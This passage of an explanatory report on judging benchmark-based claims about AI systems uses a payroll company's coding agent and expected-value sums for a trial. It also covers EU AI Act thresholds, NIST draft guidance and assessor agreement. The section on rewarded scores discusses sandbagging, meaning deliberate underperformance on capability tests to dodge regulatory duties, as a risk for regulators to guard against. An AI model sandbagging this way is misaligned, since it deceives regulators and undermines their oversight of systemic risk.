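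The sentence the company may publish includes the Java result because the overall score alone would lead readers to expect too much, as it would for the firm that works mostly in Go. The other sentence claims far more than the benchmark tested, because maintaining software involves more than fixing bugs and none of the tasks came from the company's own system. The company may not publish it, even if it later turns out to be true, because the evidence doesn't yet support it.

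### Why one validity score would hide the important gap

A manager might prefer a single number to this long table, but a total can hide a gap in the evidence. Suppose the company gives 2 points for each strong rating, 1 for moderate and 0 for weak. K gets 2 for the quality of the scores, 1 for coverage, 0 for prediction and 2 for conditions, a total of 5 out of 8. A rival agent with a strong rating for prediction and moderate ratings for the rest would also get 5. Unlike with the rival, the company would know nothing about how well K's scores predict faults in working software.

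Even if the company raised K's total to 6 by finding results on more Java tasks, it would still not know how often K breaks the payroll system, which is the main reason to hesitate. The lowest rating is a better warning than the total, but to buy the right evidence, the company also needs to know which check received that rating.

Salaudeen and colleagues likewise keep the ratings separate. For each claim based on GPQA, they rate each of the five forms of validity as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". They call these ratings subjective, and "reasonable" means only that the evidence deals with the obvious threats to validity. Averaging the ratings would make them look more precise than they are.

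### Is a $60,000 trial worth buying?

The payroll company could pay $60,000 for a trial in which K fixes 100 of last year's bugs and senior programmers look for serious faults in its changes. K passes if at most one change causes such a fault. From the evidence so far, the reviewers judge that K has a 70% chance of being fit for use without review. The company would gain $500,000 by deploying K if it is fit, and lose $1 million if it isn't.

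Without the trial, the expected value of deploying K is:

0.7 × $500,000 − 0.3 × $1,000,000 = $50,000

This is better than the $0 from not deploying K, so the company would go ahead, but only just. With these stakes, deploying K makes sense only if the chance that it is fit exceeds two-thirds:

loss / (gain + loss) = 1,000,000 / 1,500,000 ≈ 67%

The trial would pass about 90% of fit systems and 20% of unfit ones. These rates follow from its rule if a typical fit system causes serious faults in 0.5% of its changes and a typical unfit one in 3%. The company can then calculate what each result would mean:

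P(fit, given a pass) = (0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.63 / 0.69 ≈ 91%

P(fit, given a failure) = (0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.07 / 0.31 ≈ 23%

The company should therefore deploy K after a pass and reject it after a failure. The expected value of this plan, before the fee, is:

0.63 × $500,000 − 0.06 × $1,000,000 = $255,000

The trial raises the expected value by $205,000, so it is worth buying for $60,000. The increase comes entirely from cases in which K fails the trial and the company changes its mind. Rejecting K in those cases avoids an expected loss of $240,000 but gives up an expected gain of $35,000.

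If an unfit agent would cost the company only $100,000, the trial would be worth nothing. Even after a failure, deploying K would have a positive expected value:

0.07 × $500,000 − 0.24 × $100,000 = $11,000

The company would deploy K whatever the result, so it would be paying $60,000 for information it wouldn't use. The trial is also worthless when the possible loss is very large, because then even a pass wouldn't be reassuring enough to justify deploying K.

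| Loss if K is unfit | Expected value without the trial | Expected value with the trial, before the fee | Value of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $320,000 | $320,000 | $0 |
| $400,000 | $230,000 | $291,000 | $61,000 |
| $1 million | $50,000 | $255,000 | $205,000 |
| $2 million | $0 | $195,000 | $195,000 |
| $6 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The reviewers' 70% estimate is only a judgment, so the company should check whether a different figure would change its decision. With a possible loss of $1 million, the trial is worth its fee at any estimate between 40% and 87%, so the reviewers don't need to agree on an exact figure.

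The result is more sensitive to the quality of the trial. A trial that passed 80% of unfit systems instead of 20% would be worth only $25,000. A general coding benchmark could easily be that poor a test here, since an agent can solve most of the tasks and still cause serious faults elsewhere. Even a perfect trial would be worth no more than $300,000, so the company can reject any offer above that price without studying the details. This ceiling is useful because published prices for new evaluations vary enormously.

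### Alternatives to buying evidence

The company could reduce the possible loss instead of learning more about K. Suppose having programmers read every change would cut the loss from an unfit agent to $100,000 without changing the gain. Deploying K would then have an expected value of $320,000, minus the cost of the programmers' time. The trial has an expected value of $195,000 after its fee, so review is the better choice if it costs less than $125,000. This assumes the programmers would catch most of the serious faults, an assumption the company should also check.

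Expected value may also be the wrong standard for a company that could not survive the loss. After a pass, there is still about a 9% chance that K is unfit. A company that accepts at most a 5% chance of losing $1 million would not deploy K even then, so the trial would again be worth nothing.

A trial can provide enough evidence for the decision but too little for a public claim. If K passes with one serious fault in 100 changes, its true rate of serious faults could still be almost 5%. The company could reasonably deploy K and publish the trial's result, but it could not publicly claim that fewer than 1 in 100 of K's changes cause a serious fault.

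### When other people bear the loss

The calculation so far includes only the company's money. Suppose an unfit K would cause $1 million of harm: $100,000 to the company and $900,000 to its clients' employees through late wages and bank charges. If the company considered only its own share, it would find the trial worthless and deploy K at once, but the trial is worth $205,000 when everyone's losses are included.

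This is a practical reason to examine consequential validity separately, because evidence about K's accuracy can't show that the people who decide are not the people who would suffer. Salaudeen and colleagues write that validity "cannot be outsourced", because different people develop the measurements, make the claims, act on them and live with the results. They list developers, experts, risk owners and auditors as people who should take part in the review, but they include the people affected only under "other stakeholders". Before it sets its risk tolerance, the payroll company should invite someone who speaks for the employees.

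### Benchmarks in the EU AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, a verdict based on benchmarks can change a developer's legal duties. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators evaluate using technical tools, including benchmarks. The European Commission can also give a model this classification if it judges the model to have equivalent capabilities or impact. The law presumes high-impact capabilities when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so regulators do not always have to wait for test scores.

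The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its introductory text, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also says that benchmarks for assessing them should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and associated systemic risk. Regulators can compare a model's scores with those of the leading models, but they can't test whether those scores predict systemic risk the way a software firm would test a prediction about accepted code, because they would need a range of models that had already caused large-scale harm.

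Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest how to use existing benchmarks to make the comparison. They wrote the study for the Commission's research centre, but it does not represent the Commission's position. They combine a model's results on four tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming into one weighted score. A model counts as having high-impact capabilities if it scores at least as high as a reference model. They use GPT-4o as an example but leave the choice to the enforcing authority, because it depends on law, policy and acceptable risk as well as on measurement. They also recommend revising the tests and the threshold every six months.

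A combined number suits this purpose better than it suits a record of validity, because the legal definition concerns a model's overall capabilities. It can support the claim that a model performs at least as well as the reference model on a broad set of tests. It doesn't support the claim that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that coding benchmarks would be ineffective for assessing biological capabilities. They also say they did not consider whether the method is suitable for classifying models as systemic risks.

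Benchmarks can also determine how much more evidence a developer has to provide. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommend reserving the most rigorous and costly safety evaluations for models that pass a capability threshold or are intended for high-risk uses. As in the payroll calculation, expensive tests are worth most when the possible harm is large.

The code of practice that accompanies the Act takes a similar approach. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), developers who sign the code must have independent outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risk, unless a model has already been shown to be comparably safe or they can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says this safety comparison depends partly on benchmark performance. Two models with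 similar scores may behave differently, so a score used to exempt a developer from external evaluation deserves at least as much scrutiny as one used in an advertisement.

### What happens when scores are rewarded

People with a stake in a score will try to change it, and developers usually want it higher. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computation to do well on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Such spending can reflect real progress, but it can also raise a score without making the model more useful.

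The AI Act can create the opposite incentive, because developers of models classified as having systemic risk have extra duties. A developer whose model is near the threshold may therefore prefer a low score. The proposal by Hobbhahn and colleagues includes measures to prevent sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Screening in stages may strengthen the incentive to sandbag, because a model that does poorly on a cheap early test may avoid the expensive ones. Regulators should therefore investigate when an otherwise capable model gets a surprisingly low score.

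Rewards also influence which abilities people measure. Agreeing on common tests doesn't remove this problem, because automatic scoring favours some subjects. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that choosing to automate can push evaluators towards what a machine can easily score. If the payroll company rewarded its engineers for the number of bugs K closed, they would have little reason to look for the faults K introduced. The company should track both numbers after deployment, and stop rewarding closed bugs if the number of introduced faults rises.

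### Guidance for people who rely on scores

Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), written by four of the *Measurement to Meaning* researchers, reduces the method to three questions: What exactly is someone claiming, what did they test, and do the two match? In its example, a model's accuracy at arithmetic may support the claim that people can use it as a calculator, but not the claim that it is intelligent.

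The questions are simple enough for a legislator to ask at a hearing, and asking them would catch the payroll company's forbidden sentence. But to decide how strong the evidence has to be, someone still has to state the possible harm and the acceptable risk.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency, has drafted more technical guidance, called AI 800-2. It announced the draft in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The guidance is voluntary and meant mainly for technical staff. It covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective.

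The draft's practices include reporting qualified claims. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by a group at Princeton University, proposes that these claims include whether a person will supervise the system. An agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist someone but not to work alone. The payroll company applies this idea in its record by judging K for use without review, and it would need a separate verdict for use with review.

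The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) criticises the draft for giving no guidance on when to repeat an evaluation. It also points out that insurers and other readers without technical training increasingly rely on the results. A record that lapses when the system changes addresses the first problem. Reuel and colleagues' evaluation cards address the second by offering researchers and policy readers separate views of the same evidence. Civil-rights organisations also sent NIST a *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), so the readers of such guidance include both AI buyers and groups that represent people affected by AI.

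The International Network's guidance builds on the NIST draft and covers how outside evaluators should choose among existing benchmarks. It recommends recording whether each benchmark measures the property of interest directly, is conceptually related to it, or predicts a later outcome. But it explicitly excludes the interpretation of results, so an evaluator who follows it still needs a way to reach a verdict.

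A second NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), builds a customised assessment around an organisation's own objectives. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, comments that the aim should not be to show that a system has "passed". For the payroll company, "K passed" would be a poor summary of even a successful trial, because it leaves out the software, the kind of fault and the number of changes examined.

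### Would another assessor reach the same verdict?

No published study seems to have tested whether independent assessors, given the same claims and evidence, reach the same verdicts. On related tasks, agreement has varied. Reuel and colleagues had two reviewers sort 730 recommendations about evaluation into categories. Their chance-corrected agreement was between 0.87 and 0.90 for the categories that allowed only one label, but sorting recommendations is probably easier than weighing evidence. Agreement was only 0.52 when Bean and colleagues' reviewers answered questions about benchmarks, and it was even lower when practitioners judged which test items were relevant to a use.

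A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give several assessors the same 40 claims, each with the same file of evidence, and have them work separately. Suppose two assessors agree on 30 of the 40 verdicts, and each chooses "supported if narrowed" 60% of the time and the other two verdicts 20% each. They would agree on 44% of the claims by chance, so their corrected agreement is:

(0.75 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44) ≈ 0.55

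The researchers should also compare the narrower claims that the assessors write. Two assessors can both choose "supported if narrowed" for the seller's claim about K, while one limits the claim to public bug-fixing tasks and the other to all bugs in common programming languages. A buyer would form very different expectations from those two claims.

Agreement among assessors wouldn't prove their verdicts right, since assessors with the same training may make the same mistakes. To check accuracy, researchers could give assessors claims whose outcomes only the researchers know, such as a claim that an agent's code would not cause serious faults. Claims marked as supported should turn out true more often than the others.

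Until someone runs such a test, an organisation can at least measure disagreement among its own reviewers. Each reviewer should write down a verdict and the reasons for it before they meet, because people who hear a senior colleague's opinion first may adopt it. If the reviewers disagree about whether the evidence is strong enough, the organisation can calculate whether the disagreement affects the decision, as the payroll company did with its 70% estimate. If they disagree about what the claim means, they should rewrite it before paying for more evidence.
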